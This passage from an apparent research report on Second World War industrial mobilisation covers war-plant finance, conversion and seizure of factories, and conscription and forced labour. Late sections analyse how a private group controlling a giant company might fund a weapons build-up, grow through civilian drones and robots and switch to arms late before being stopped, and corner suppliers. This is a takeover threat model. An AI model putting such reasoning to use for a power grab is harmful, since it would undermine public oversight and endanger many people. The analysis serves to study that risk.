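The tax write-off left the most risk with the company. A firm that paid 40 percent of its profits in tax would save $4 million by deducting the whole cost of a $10 million plant, but it would still lose $6 million if the plant proved worthless. Wartime taxes on excess profits later made the deduction worth much more. Companies used it for about $6.5 billion of plant, but mostly for small projects, and War Department certificates averaged less than $300,000.

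Companies also needed cash for wages and materials before they delivered anything. From 1941 the army and navy could advance up to half of a contract's price. From 1942 they could also guarantee bank loans to contractors, known as V loans after the Federal Reserve regulation that governed them. Jacoby and Saulnier (1947), in *Effects of War on the Business Credit Market, 1940-45*, count $10.3 billion of these loans authorised by the end of 1945, with an average guarantee of 85 percent. At that average, a bank lending $1 million would risk $150,000. If the government cancelled a quarter or more of a borrower's war contracts, the borrower could suspend repayment of a matching share of the loan, so even companies with good credit wanted V loans.

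Cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts protected firms against cost overruns, a serious risk when making something for the first time. The government reimbursed the contractor's allowable costs and added a fee agreed in advance. If a bomber order had an estimated cost of $100 million and a fee of $5 million, and the work cost $120 million, the government paid $125 million. Because the fee was fixed, the contractor earned nothing extra by running up costs, but it also had little reason to keep them down.

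| Arrangement | Risk the government took | Risk left with the company or bank |
|---|---|---|
| Five-year tax write-off | Less tax revenue, or later revenue | Any loss on the plant beyond the tax saved |
| Emergency Plant Facilities contract | Cost of the plant | Late or refused approval; production costs |
| Defense Plant Corporation lease | Cost and post-war value of the plant | Production costs |
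| Advance payment | Contractor fails after receiving the money | Finishing the order at the agreed price |
| V loan | Most of the loan | The rest of the loan |
| Cost-plus-fixed-fee contract | Cost overruns | Disallowed costs |

The cheapest guarantee was for machine tools, the lathes, grinders and milling machines that every other factory needed. Toolmakers, mostly small firms, were wary of expanding for a boom that might not last. The Defense Plant Corporation ordered tools before it had users for them and paid 30 percent in advance. When a manufacturer bought a tool, the corporation's order for it lapsed. The corporation's parent bank committed about $1.9 billion to these orders and had to keep less than $3 million of tools, according to Henderson's *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation*. Nearly half of the country's machine tools made from 1941 to 1945 went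 through these orders. The promise cost so little because the same government was paying for the factories that bought the tools. A private buyer could make the same promise, but would have to keep the tools if its forecast was wrong.

### What the money built

The Defense Plant Corporation spent about $9.2 billion on some 2,300 projects, which is 37 percent of White's $25 billion total for new industrial capacity. All government agencies together, including the army and navy, which also built plants directly, accounted for about two-thirds. American Affairs mistakenly attributes that two-thirds to the Corporation alone.

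Public money dominated most in industries that had barely existed before the war or had to grow many times over. The table combines figures from Henderson and the air force history with capacity shares that Jesse Jones, who ran the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, published in 1951. The Independent Institute reprints Jones's shares.

| Industry | Public share of new wartime plant | Defense Plant Corporation's share of national capacity, end of war |
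|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and engines | 89% | 71% |
| Aluminium metal | Practically all | 58% |
| Magnesium | Practically all | 90% |
| Synthetic rubber | All | 96% |

The right-hand column is lower because it also counts older private plants, and because other agencies paid for some of the new ones.

These factories took a long time to affect output. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, none of the new combat-aircraft plants authorised since June 1940 had produced an aircraft, and none reached full production before 1943. Extensions to older plants, some paid for by Britain and France, accounted for most of the aircraft programme through 1942. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation and its subsidiaries approved $2.6 billion of plant in the first quarter of 1942, more than in all of 1941, but this came too late to explain why munitions output began to accelerate in January. Public finance for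 new plants explains more of the very high output of 1943 and 1944 than of the fastest growth.

By the end of 1943, the country had also clearly built more munitions factories than it could use. One aircraft factory in New Orleans cost over $23 million and delivered two transport planes before the war ended. A state that fears defeat can accept such waste, but a private group would have to find the money for it.

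### The gold rush

Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare munitions production in 1942 to the gold rush of 1849 because everyone could see the profit to be made in both. Gold sold for more than it cost to dig up, and the government would pay more for munitions than they cost to make. Corporate profits after tax had risen about 40 percent since 1939. When DuPont began building a powder plant at Charlestown, Indiana, the town's population grew from 800 to 15,000 as people came for work. Outsiders also entered the war industries, most famously Henry Kaiser, who used the war to move into shipbuilding, steel, magnesium and aircraft.

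Much of the evidence fits this explanation. Companies that had refused to build plants in 1940 built them readily, without being ordered to, once the government took the risk of owning them. The timing tests described earlier also count against the Controlled Materials Plan as the cause of the surge.

The comparison with the gold rush is weaker on who directed the work. Nobody told the miners of 1849 where to dig, but officials decided what each Defense Plant Corporation factory would make, usually picked the company, and often picked the site. The War Department wanted new plants at least 200 miles from the borders, and got them there only where it was willing to pay. Profit made companies willing to do what officials had already chosen, but it did not keep the parts of the programme in balance. In March 1942 two officers warned the Army-Navy Munitions Board that the country would soon have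 plants that were useless for lack of equipment or materials, and tanks without guns.

Another difficulty is that where one supplier controls a necessary material or skill, offering more money may raise the price sooner than it raises output. Landon-Lane and Rockoff use Alcoa as an example of a company that responded to good terms, because it had been slow to expand before the Defense Plant Corporation's contracts and its output tripled between 1941 and 1943. But Alcoa had made all of the country's raw aluminium since 1888 and could bargain hard. Jones negotiated with its chairman in person and proposed a deal that gave Alcoa 15 percent of the profits from the government's new plants and made the government responsible for any losses. After months of delay and controversy, less than a tenth of the planned new capacity was ready by the time of Pearl Harbor.

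The most serious objection is that the money depended on state powers. Jacoby and Saulnier put war spending at an annual rate of $9 billion before Pearl Harbor and $89 billion from January 1944 to the end of the war, when the country's total output was about $198 billion a year. The government could spend 45 percent of national output on war because it could tax people, borrow against future taxes, and sell bonds to the Federal Reserve, which created new money to buy them. *Federal Loan Agency*, an account of the government's wartime lending bodies, records that the United States guaranteed everything the Defense Plant Corporation's parent bank borrowed, so the corporation's money depended on the same powers. Landon-Lane and Rockoff acknowledge the money creation and treat it as another similarity to the gold rush of 1849, when new gold also expanded the money supply. For a group outside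 government, however, it is a difference, because the government's ability to pay companies rested on compulsion even though the companies themselves joined the wartime rush without it.

### Guaranteed finance now

Russia has used a more direct method since invading Ukraine. A law of 25 February 2022, the day after the invasion, lets the state make banks lend to arms makers on terms it sets. The former investment banker Craig Kennedy estimated in *Russia's Hidden War Debt* (2025) that this accounted for $210 billion to $250 billion of bank lending between mid-2022 and late 2024, most of it outside the official defence budget. Directed lending is a command power over money because a Russian bank cannot refuse an order to lend, whereas an American bank in 1942 could decline to make a V loan. If the arms makers cannot repay, the state will have to rescue the banks or let depositors bear the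 loss.

The United States has relied on long-term promises to buy. In January 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed Martin announced a seven-year framework agreement to expand production of the interceptor missiles used in Patriot air defence, and similar agreements with the missile maker RTX followed in February. The companies agree to expand their factories in return for years of expected orders, with payments arranged to protect their early cash flow. These agreements address the problem of 1940 less completely, because the companies own much of the new plant and the orders still depend on Congress appropriating the money later.

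Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the president support industrial capacity with purchases, loans and guarantees. In July 2025 the Pentagon bought a stake in MP Materials, which mines rare earths and makes magnets from them, guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years, and promised that the magnets from its new factory would have buyers. This closely resembles the wartime machine-tool orders. Other awards are smaller. In October 2026 the administration announced up to $150 million of Title III money for oil refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). The Dodge-Chicago plant alone cost more than that in 1940s dollars, and about $3.5 billion in today's dollars.

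### Whether private capital can match it

Consumer prices are now roughly twenty times what they were during the war. On that basis:

- all American wartime investment in industrial plant: $25 billion × 20 = $500 billion, over about five years
- the Defense Plant Corporation: $9.2 billion × 20 = $184 billion

In early 2026 Amazon told investors to expect capital spending of about $200 billion for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. The total, $490 billion to $520 billion, is about as much as the United States invested in industrial plant during the whole war, and Amazon alone planned to spend more than the Defense Plant Corporation did.

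The comparison overstates the companies' capacity in some ways. Wartime plant investment was much larger relative to the economy. $25 billion was 13 percent of national output in 1943, and 13 percent of American output today would be about $4 trillion. The companies have also committed their money to data centres. Capital spending on this scale already takes well over a third of their combined revenue, which was about $1.3 trillion in 2025, so they could not add an arms programme of the same size without cutting something else or finding new investors.

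A private build-up would not need to match the whole American war effort, though. All the aircraft plant built between 1940 and 1945 cost $3.84 billion, or about $77 billion now. A group that controlled one of these companies could pay for factories on that scale. Private capital has therefore come closer to matching the state's ability to fund plant than any other part of its financial power, at least for the few people who direct the very largest firms.

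A guaranteed buyer is harder to replace. A wartime manufacturer received money for every bomber it delivered, and used it to pay wages and order parts for the next one. A group that makes weapons for its own use sells nothing, so income from some other business has to pay for them. If a drone costs $2,000, a million of them cost $2 billion. A giant company could afford that, but it might not be able to afford many millions of drones, or a force that needs constant replacement. The group would also have to explain the spending to shareholders, lenders and auditors, who had no reason to question a wartime factory with an army contract.

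Civilian products avoid much of this problem. Companies demanded guarantees in 1940 because a bomber plant had little value without a war. A factory for general-purpose robots or delivery drones has lawful customers, so investors may finance it without a government guarantee, and sales can pay for each expansion. This fits the route Davidson and colleagues consider more plausible, in which a company builds its industrial base through ordinary business and switches to weapons late. After the switch, the company would be spending its reserves and would need to finish before they ran out or somebody stopped it.

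## Conversion, requisition and seizure of plants

When the United States entered the war, only about 15 percent of its industrial production was going to military use. Most of the machines and skilled workers that a bigger arms programme needed were still making civilian goods. A government can free them for arms production by banning the manufacture of those goods, which leaves the owners in charge of plants that need other work. It can also requisition a building or its machines and put them to a new use, or seize a working company and run it, usually with the same workers making the same product. These measures differed greatly in how much they raised output, though people often call them all "conversion".

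### The end of civilian car production

On 1 January 1942 the Office of Production Management, the War Production Board's predecessor, froze sales of new cars, according to *The Auto Industry Goes to War*. Another order that month stopped production of cars and light trucks after 2 February. Officials had postponed the deadline from 15 January after more than 400 car dealers met a House committee, according to Seton Hall University's *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production* (1942). The government reserved the roughly 520,000 new cars left in stock for doctors, police officers and other essential drivers, according to Automotive History's *January 31, 1942*. The factories made no more civilian cars until the second half of 1945, though they kept making trucks for the army.

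The ban was one of about 350 limitation orders that the government issued during the war, most of them in 1942. These orders generally barred companies from making certain products and left them to find something else to make. A speaker in *Converting Industry* (1942), a discussion held in Washington at the War Production Board's request, said many companies probably could not stay in business without military work. A maker of orange squeezers had already switched to gauges, and the typewriter industry was about to start making guns, according to the government weekly *Victory* (1942).

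From April 1942, an order required locomotive builders to get permission before starting production, and within days officials and the industry had settled which company would build which type, according to the railway-history page *War Production Board*.

Car companies had good reason not to convert before they had to. A company that stopped making cars while its rivals kept selling them would have lost customers, perhaps for good. Alfred Sloan, the head of General Motors, also worried about the cost of converting the plants and then converting them back after the war, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. The order dealt with the worry about losing customers to rivals by stopping car production at every company at once.

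### How much of a car factory could make weapons

General-purpose lathes and grinders could often work on weapons parts, while machines built for one car part often had to go into storage. In Geschelin (1942), in *Conversion for War*, the subject is how car plants converted with virtually no new machine tools. The comparison there between a Cadillac car engine and an Allison aircraft engine shows why this was difficult:

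| Part | Cadillac car engine | Allison aircraft engine |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting rod | 25 operations | 93 operations |
| Crankshaft | 62 operations | 80 operations |
| Cylinder block | 1 piece | 17 pieces |

If every operation took the same time and the machines could do all of them, a shop that can perform 9,300 operations a day could make 372 Cadillac connecting rods or 100 Allison ones. Even a complete and successful conversion would yield far fewer engines than the plant had made before.

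Conversion also took months of downtime, according to EBSCO, and companies laid off many workers until war jobs were ready. Roosevelt wanted 60,000 aircraft, 45,000 tanks and 20,000 anti-aircraft guns in 1942, and a study that Donald Nelson released in February found that this was possible only if many civilian plants converted. Nelson set aside the next six months for conversion, according to *Victory*.

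In December 1940 Walter Reuther of the United Automobile Workers proposed using the car industry's spare capacity to build 500 aircraft a day. In March 1942 he and Charles Wilson, the president of General Motors, were still arguing over whether the car companies had converted as quickly as possible, according to a newspaper report, *Debate; Reuther Plan ‑ WPR and C.E. Wilson* (1942).

It is hard to say how much of the country's output came from converted plants rather than new ones, because the main production figures are broken down by type of weapon, not by the history of the factory. The official pamphlet *Conversion* estimated that the men and machines that had made $20 billion of goods the previous year could switch to war production. For comparison, munitions output rose by $23.1 billion in 1942. But the pamphlet was meant to urge companies to convert, and machines that made $20 billion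 of civilian goods would not necessarily make $20 billion of weapons.

The car companies' war record overstates what their old factories did. Thorpe's *The American Warfare State* lists car-industry plants in war production in 1944 and marks several as new construction, including the Dodge plant in Chicago and a Buick plant in the same area. In these cases the companies contributed managers, engineers and experience of mass production, and the government paid for the buildings. According to the War Production Board, plants operated by the armed services made a considerable share of the guns and ammunition.

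The new aircraft factories did not reach full production before 1943, so existing plants, including converted ones, probably mattered most in 1942. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* says the work of providing aircraft production capacity was virtually complete within a year of Pearl Harbor.

Conversion could also do damage. Some locomotive works switched to making tanks when the country needed locomotives more, and truck plants that switched to making aircraft left the army short of trucks later.

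### Closing factories to free space in Britain

Britain was short of buildings as well as workers. Emergency regulations dating from 1939 let ministers take possession of premises and other property and compensate the owners. This gave them space immediately, whereas new buildings would have taken months. But civilian firms were still using many of the buildings ministers wanted, each running at part of its capacity because the government had cut supplies.

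In the House of Commons, Oliver Lyttelton, the President of the Board of Trade, defended a policy called concentration of production. For example, if four hosiery mills each run at half capacity, two of them could make the same number of stockings at full capacity. The other two could close, which would free their buildings and the people who heated, guarded and maintained them. According to an official statement of the policy in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, part-time working across a whole industry frees no floor space.

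The firms that stayed open, called nucleus firms, got government help with labour and raw materials. They paid compensation to the firms that closed. The government promised to help the closed firms reopen after the war, according to *Industry in War Time*, a press report from the scheme's first weeks. A nucleus firm had to ensure that the closed firm's machinery stayed intact unless the government requisitioned the premises, according to a minister in Hansard (1941).

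Ministers asked firms to arrange this among themselves. The firms were not bargaining freely, though, because the government controlled their supplies.

The results come from ministers' answers in Hansard (1941) and Hansard (1943), and from a *Daily Telegraph* report that a New Zealand newspaper relayed in Wairarapa Times-Age's *Industrial Economy* (1941):

| Date | Workers released or about to be | Floor space (million square feet) | Factories closed or closing |
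|---|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | Nearly 110,000 | 16.5 | Not given |
| October 1941 | 145,000 | 45 | 950 |
| May 1943 | Not given | Not given | 3,294 |

The October figure for floor space looks high because it is almost three times the July figure, while the number of workers grew by only about a third. The newspaper may have counted space that the government obtained in other ways. Even so, 45 million square feet is about seven times the size of the Dodge-Chicago plant.

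If all the space came from the 950 factories, they averaged about 47,000 square feet and 150 workers each. Buildings of that size are more useful for storage or making small parts than for assembling bombers. Some of the space was used for storage, which helped arms production only indirectly, by freeing better buildings.

### Moving whole factories in the Soviet Union

The Soviet Union went much further in 1941, when it moved factories out of the path of the German invasion. By the usual Soviet count, it moved 1,523 industrial enterprises between July and November. Workers took the machines apart, loaded them onto trains and reassembled them in the Urals, Siberia and Central Asia, sometimes before the new buildings had roofs. The tank works at Kharkov moved about 1,000 miles to Nizhny Tagil in the Urals and was making T-34s again before the end of the year.

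The Soviet state already owned the factories it evacuated in 1941, so it did not need to requisition them, but it did need control of the railways, the receiving sites and the workers. The evacuation reduced output in the short run, and aircraft production in November was less than a third of September's level. Its main benefit was to save capacity that Germany would otherwise have captured or destroyed. The large production increases of 1942 depended on that capacity, but a country that is not being invaded would gain nothing from such a move.

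### Seizing a running company

American plant seizures were mostly a way to settle labour disputes. Waxman and Weitzman (2020), in *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure*, count more than four dozen seizures during such disputes in the Second World War. According to the Independent Institute, President Truman made 28 seizures in labour disputes between April 1945 and August 1946, a period that runs well past the end of the war. Blackman's history lists 71 presidential seizures in all.

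The government rarely seized a badly run plant to raise its output. The best-known case is Brewster Aeronautical, which the navy took over in April 1942 because it was failing to deliver aircraft. The navy soon returned the company under new management, but production remained disappointing and the navy cancelled the company's contract in 1944.

*The Army and Industrial Manpower*, the army's official history of the subject, describes several labour cases in detail. The seizure of S. A. Woods, a Boston company that made artillery shells and woodworking machinery, shows the usual steps:

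1. On 1 August 1942 the National War Labor Board, which ruled on wartime disputes, ordered Woods to accept three union demands.
2. Woods refused, and on 18 August the board referred the case to the president.
3. The next day Roosevelt signed an executive order directing the War Department to take possession.
4. Army officers took charge. They normally left the existing managers to run the plant, and the text of one Roosevelt order required this "to the maximum degree possible". The managers at Woods would not cooperate and owned a controlling interest, so the department hired a Texas maker of cotton machinery to run the company.
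5. The new operator accepted the board's terms. The government kept the plant until August 1945.

The shell plant was in full production when the army seized it, so the seizure restored no lost output, though it probably prevented a strike. The army could later buy shells more cheaply elsewhere and wanted to end the contracts. Officials told it to keep ordering because they feared that closing the plant would undermine the government's labour policy.

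Seizure restored production at North American Aviation in June 1941 and at Air Associates, a small maker of aircraft parts, that October. The Air Associates board also replaced the company's managers at the War Department's urging. The company fell behind again within three months of getting its plant back, and improved only after the old managers regained control.

By late 1943 the government was seizing businesses that had little to do with weapons. The army took over tanneries in Massachusetts that processed leather for pocketbooks. An official in the army's labour branch wrote privately that "the government doesn't care about the production of these plants as such" and that it wanted to enforce its ban on strikes. In April 1944 soldiers carried Sewell Avery, chairman of the retailer Montgomery Ward, out of his office. Waxman and Weitzman note that he could still manage most of the company's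 affairs by telephone.

Britain's takeover of Short Brothers in 1943 was more directly about production. The company built Stirling bombers and Sunderland flying boats, and the Ministry of Aircraft Production was unhappy with its management. The government used wartime regulations to acquire the shares and install new managers, so the company kept its workers, designs and contracts. It is hard to tell how much this raised output, because the air force was already switching from the Stirling to the better Lancaster.

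### What the law allowed

The army's history traces the authority for the 1941 seizures to the Selective Training and Service Act of 1940. Congress passed a broader law, the Smith-Connally Act, in June 1943 after a wave of strikes, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Smith–Connally Act and Labor Battles on the Home Front*. The act let the president seize any plant, mine or facility whose products might be useful to the war effort.

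The earliest seizures had a weaker legal basis than the army's history suggests. Justice Felix Frankfurter later counted twelve seizures by Roosevelt before the Smith-Connally Act. Existing law had authorised three, and six more came after Congress had declared war. The other three took place between June and December 1941, the period in which the government seized North American and Air Associates.

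Frankfurter was writing in the case that set the main limit on such seizures. In April 1952, during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills a few hours before a planned strike. Smith-Connally had expired by then, and Congress had refused in 1947 to give the president a similar power. The Defense Production Act allowed the government to take property, but government lawyers called its procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

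The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. The president's power to take the mills had to come from Congress or the Constitution, and the majority found that neither granted it, according to FindLaw's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice William Douglas added that even a week's seizure is a taking for which the government must pay, and that only Congress can raise the money.

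*Youngstown Co. v. Sawyer* restricts a president who acts alone, but leaves Congress free to authorise seizures. In that U.S. Supreme Court case, Justice Robert Jackson pointed to two lawful routes that Truman had not used. Truman could have seized a plant that failed to comply with a compulsory government order, or had the government take property under the Defense Production Act and pay for it. Congress let the Act's power to take property expire in 1953. The power to seize plants for failing to comply with orders also appears in *10 USC 2538*, which applies when the country is at war or war is imminent.

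### Which of these raised output

The ban on civilian production probably did the most to raise war output. It released factories, engineers and workers on a large scale and gave companies a strong reason to look for war work. But it cannot explain why munitions output began to accelerate in January 1942, because the car lines were still running that month and conversion took many more months.

The ban's effect is also hard to separate from that of money. The government placed over $100 billion of war contracts in the first half of 1942, more than the whole economy had produced in any peacetime year. Companies would have wanted many of those contracts even without the ban, but some would have kept making cars or refrigerators too, as they had in 1941. War orders would then have competed with civilian work for the same machines and workers.

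Requisition and concentration gave Britain useful space sooner than new construction could have, though the effect on weapons output was probably modest. Seizure mainly prevented or ended stoppages. This could be valuable when one plant made a part that many others needed, but there is little evidence that seizure accounts for much of the growth in production.

### What a private owner can do

An outside group can buy or lease a factory and then convert it without anyone's order. A lease is quicker and cheaper, but the landlord can restrict how the tenant uses the building. Buying a whole company brings trained workers, designs and supply contracts along with the plant. The buyer can also replace the managers, which is much of what the British government did at Short Brothers.

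A merger can also reproduce concentration on a small scale. A company that owns four half-used factories can move its civilian work into two of them and use the others for something else. Four separate companies that agreed to do the same might break competition law, whereas the wartime British government asked companies to do it.

All of this depends on finding owners who will sell. A determined owner like Avery could refuse any price, and other owners would ask for more once they noticed someone was buying up the industry. Regulators can delay or block a large merger, and workers can leave.

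The greater difficulty is that buying one factory does not stop the others from producing. Suppose a supplier makes 1,000 motors a day and ten companies each take 100. A group that buys one of the companies and switches it to armed drones still has only 100 motors a day. The other nine will meanwhile win the customers it has abandoned and want more motors to serve them. A limitation order on those nine would free 900 motors a day.

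To get the same result privately, the group would have to outbid the nine companies for the motors, buy them all, or pay the supplier to serve nobody else. Any of these might work for one specialised part, but a large build-up needs dozens of parts and machine tools. Doing this for all of them would quickly raise both the cost and the number of rivals with a reason to complain to the authorities.

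## Conscription and direction of labour

In wartime, factories and the armed forces need many of the same people. Some governments responded by directing labour, but the four largest weapons producers of the Second World War differed greatly in how far they went. American officials never had a general power to order civilians into factories, while British officials had that power but used it sparingly. The Soviet Union made it a crime to leave a job without permission, and Germany brought in millions of foreigners and forced most of them to work.

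### Britain: registration, permission and the threat of an order

A defence regulation of May 1940 gave the British Minister of Labour, Ernest Bevin, control over civilian workers. Bevin, a former dockers' leader, disliked compulsion and was especially reluctant to order people to work for private employers, but a forecast at the end of 1940 led him to use compulsion. According to *Manpower*, the official history of the subject (Parker, 1957), a government committee calculated that by the end of 1941 the armed forces would need 1.75 million more men and the munitions industries almost 1.5 million more workers, most of them women.

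Bevin's ministry built its controls in stages:

1. From March 1941 it made people register at local offices, one age group at a time. Registration eventually covered men over military age and women from 18, up to the age of 51.
2. Officials interviewed those who seemed able to do more important work and offered them a choice of urgent vacancies.
3. If a person refused, officials could issue a direction, a legal order to take a particular job. The person could appeal to a local board with one member from the employers, one from the workers and a chairman chosen by the minister.
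4. The Essential Work Order, also of March 1941, kept workers in the jobs that mattered. In a listed workplace, nobody could quit without permission from a National Service officer, and the employer could not dismiss anyone without it either, except for serious misconduct.

The Essential Work Order also required the employer to pay a guaranteed wage and meet set standards of pay and welfare. Parker thinks this exchange made it perhaps the least resented form of compulsion that civilians faced. Bevin told the House of Commons that officials had listed 10,409 workplaces under the Order by 18 July 1941, but he would not say how many people worked in them (Hansard, 1941). According to Parker, the Order covered about 3.5 million workers in June and between 5 and 5.8 million in December, and coverage peaked at 8.6 million two years later.

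The order restricted workers less than its terms suggest. Between 1941 and 1945 workers made 6.9 million applications to leave their jobs, and officials granted 79 percent of them. In 1943, when the order covered more than 8 million people, officials refused about 370,000 applications. Some workers presumably never applied because they expected a refusal, so these figures understate the order's effect.

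Britain also conscripted women. Appeals for volunteers had fallen well short of the 30,000 a month that the women's services wanted. In December 1941 Parliament made unmarried women and childless widows between 20 and 30 liable for service. They could choose between the services, civil defence and industry, and about 27 percent of those who registered chose the services. From January 1942 most women of that age also had to find work through an employment exchange. Women with children under 14 at home were exempt. By June 1943 the working population included 2.2 million more women than in 1939.

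Officials issued 1,086,698 directions during the war, but 762,041 sent men to building sites, often in remote places. The other 325,000 or so covered all other work. By comparison, the number of people making equipment and supplies for the forces rose by 3.9 million between 1939 and 1943. Officials had issued only about 14,000 directions by the end of 1941 and about 35,000 by the middle of 1942, when much of the growth in British weapons output had already happened.

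Parker concludes that the power to compel workers acted mainly as indirect pressure, because people who knew that officials could use it usually agreed to go. That is plausible, but the effect of the threat is hard to separate from the effects of patriotism and pay. Average weekly earnings of manual workers rose by 82 percent between October 1938 and July 1944, partly through overtime, while the official cost-of-living index rose by about 30 percent. Compulsion also had limits. An order of July 1940 banned most strikes, yet the country lost 3.7 million working days to disputes in 1944, almost three times as many as in 1938.

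### Dividing people among the services and industries

By 1942 Britain was running out of people, and the government began to ration them much as the American Controlled Materials Plan later rationed steel. *Manpower*, a chapter in another official history of the British war economy, describes the first budget that covered the whole economy. For the eighteen months from July 1942, the services and industry asked for about 2.7 million more men and women. Officials thought they could find 1.6 million. Churchill proposed where to cut, and the War Cabinet broadly agreed:

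| Thousands of people, July 1942 to December 1943 | Requested | Cut | Allocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy and shipbuilding | 509 | 75 | +434 |
| Army and Ministry of Supply | 957 | 606 | +351 |
| Air force and aircraft production | 1,075 | 325 | +750 |
| Civil defence | 0 | 75 | −75 |
| Other | 135 | 19 | +116 |
| Total | 2,676 | 1,100 | 1,576 |

With the cuts, the army might end up four divisions smaller than planned, and the air force would have about 57 fewer squadrons during 1943. The budget allowed ministers to see that their programmes were incompatible before the factories ran short of workers. Before the budget, ministers had settled urgent claims one at a time, and employers' estimates of how many workers they needed had proved unreliable.

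### The United States: the draft as a substitute

The American surge began with about nine million people out of work. *Mobilizing Labor*, a chapter of a history of the wartime administration, puts unemployment at about four million at the end of 1941, somewhat below Gropman's figure. Skilled metalworkers were scarce in many places as early as the autumn of 1940, but employers coped by splitting skilled jobs into simpler ones and promoting partly trained workers. General labour shortages did not become acute until 1943, when munitions output was already close to its peak, and then only in some areas.

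*Allocating Labor Supply*, a later chapter of the same history, attributes the movement into war work largely to much higher earnings there, and also to new kinds of jobs for women and pressure from the draft. Government recruiting played little part. About seven million people entered the labour market between 1940 and 1943, and the average working week in manufacturing rose from 37 hours to 45.

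Industries with low wages or bad conditions, such as foundries, textile mills and lumber camps, could not keep enough workers. These shortages are weaker evidence against relying on pay than they seem, because the government controlled wages. A foundry that wanted to pay more needed approval from the War Labor Board, which in several cases gave it to help recruitment.

Roosevelt created the War Manpower Commission in April 1942 to coordinate the supply of labour, but it could not force anyone to take a job. It relied mainly on local agreements under which employers would not hire workers from essential firms without a certificate of release. In November 1943 officials in San Diego, San Francisco and Los Angeles refused between 2 and 8 percent of requests for certificates. Workers could also get round the system by provoking their employer into firing them.

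Turnover stayed very high. In September 1943, 6.3 percent of manufacturing workers quit. Boeing had to employ a total of 250,000 people at its Seattle plant over the three years from June 1940 to end up with 39,000 on the payroll.

In September 1943 the commission and the procurement agencies started a stronger programme on the Pacific coast, where shortages were worst. Committees ranked plants by urgency, limited how many people each could employ, and sent job seekers to the most urgent plants first. The programme helped mostly by making employers state their needs more honestly and by steering new contracts to places with more workers, but it did not reduce turnover. In early 1945 the commission tried to move workers by lowering the limits at less essential plants, but the attempt collapsed in New Bedford, Massachusetts, and moved few workers in other places.

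The draft gave officials more leverage, at least over fit men of military age. Draft boards could defer a man because his job was essential, and he could lose the deferment if he left. By September 1943 they had deferred 2.1 million men for farm work and 1.5 million for all other occupations. In February 1943 draft officials also listed jobs, mostly in luxury goods and services, whose holders would no longer be deferred, even if they had children. These men had two months to find more useful work. Congress objected, and officials withdrew the order that December.

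The most direct threat came in December 1944, when deferred men who changed jobs without their draft board's consent began to risk being drafted. The army agreed to take such men even if they failed its physical standards, and inducted about 45,000 of them by June 1945. It then usually offered to let them return to their old jobs as reservists, and few refused. This arrangement was close to directed labour, but the men inducted were a tiny share of the workforce.

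Congress considered going further several times. A 1943 bill, which its sponsors revised in January 1944, would have made men from 18 to 65 and women from 18 to 50 liable for war work. The War and Navy Departments supported it, and Roosevelt asked for a national service law in two successive annual messages. Unions, employers and farm groups opposed the bill, and many union and business leaders regarded national service as forced labour. Officials could not agree whether the Manpower Commission or the draft system should run national service.

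In February 1945 the House passed a narrower bill for men of draft age. The Senate preferred a milder version, the House rejected the compromise, and the approach of victory in Europe ended the effort. *Allocating Labor Supply* gives the most convincing reason for the failure: shortages never held back production enough to force Congress to act. According to the history, some law would probably have passed if the war had lasted another three months.

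### The Soviet Union: quitting as a crime

Soviet controls were much harsher and began before the German invasion. The Presidium of the Supreme Soviet's decree of 26 June 1940, published in English as *Hours Lengthened and Freedom to Change Work Lost* (1940), lengthened the working day and banned people from leaving a job without the director's permission. Workers who left anyway could be imprisoned for two to four months. Those who missed work without good reason faced up to six months of corrective labour, which meant staying in the same job on up to a quarter less pay. An earlier rule counted arriving twenty minutes late as missing work. Directors who failed to prosecute offenders could also be taken to court.

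The Soviet state combined these penalties with payment. According to the Evening Post's *Labour in Russia* (1940), it gave ministers the power in October 1940 to move engineers and skilled workers anywhere in the country. It paid for the move and added a bonus, but treated refusal to go as quitting.

After the invasion the penalties grew. Under a decree of 26 December 1941, leaving a military plant became desertion, and military courts could impose five to eight years in the labour camps. A law of February 1942 made men from 16 to 55 and women from 16 to 45 liable for work. Sokolov, in *Forced Labor in Soviet Industry*, prints the convictions by year, which give these totals for 1940 to 1945:

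- 7.3 million for absence or lateness
- 1.4 million for leaving a job, under the 1940 decree
- 0.9 million for leaving a job, under the 1941 decree

Sokolov's own text gives higher figures for some years, so the totals are approximate. Some people also appear in them more than once.

The first decree kept people in their jobs. In iron and steel, monthly turnover fell from 6.6 percent just before it to 1.9 percent at the end of 1940. But enforcement was much less consistent than the penalties suggest. Managers who needed their workers hid absences, and at one point some 200,000 people convicted of deserting their jobs were still at large, many of them working elsewhere. The decrees also could not replace the skills of workers who had left for the front. Labour productivity fell widely during the war as women and teenagers replaced trained men and whole factories moved east.

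### Germany: forced foreign labour

Germany used foreign workers to keep its factories running while it drafted its own men. In August 1944 the employment rolls listed 5.7 million foreign civilians and 1.9 million prisoners of war, together a fifth of the labour force, according to the National WWII Museum's *Nazi Forced Labor Policy in Eastern Europe*. These figures exclude concentration-camp prisoners.

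The museum describes all the civilians as forced labourers. Spoerer's *Forced Labor in the Third Reich* excludes people from neutral or friendly countries, who could go home. It also warns that it is hard to call anyone from an occupied country a volunteer, because the occupiers put pressure on the population. Muzeum Pamięci's *Forced Labour on behalf of the Third Reich* reports that over the whole war Germany exploited more than 13.5 million foreigners on its own territory, and perhaps 12 million more people in the lands it occupied. The Geneva Convention barred prisoners of war from arms production, but Germany put large numbers of Soviet prisoners to work in it, according to Bildung NS-Zwangsarbeit's *Groups of Forced Labourers*.

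Common estimates put deaths among those forced to work inside Germany at about 2.5 million, mostly Soviet prisoners of war and concentration-camp prisoners. Western European civilian workers died at far lower rates.

Forced workers' output varied with their treatment. German wartime estimates often put Soviet civilians at 80 percent or more of a German worker's output, prisoners of war in the mines at about half, and camp prisoners often lower still. These figures are rough, and the employers and officials who supplied them had reasons to distort them. Hunger accounted for much of the difference, and some mines raised output by feeding prisoners better. Even a worker half as productive as a German added to German output, and the regime did not count the workers' deaths as a loss to itself.

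### What the comparison can and cannot show

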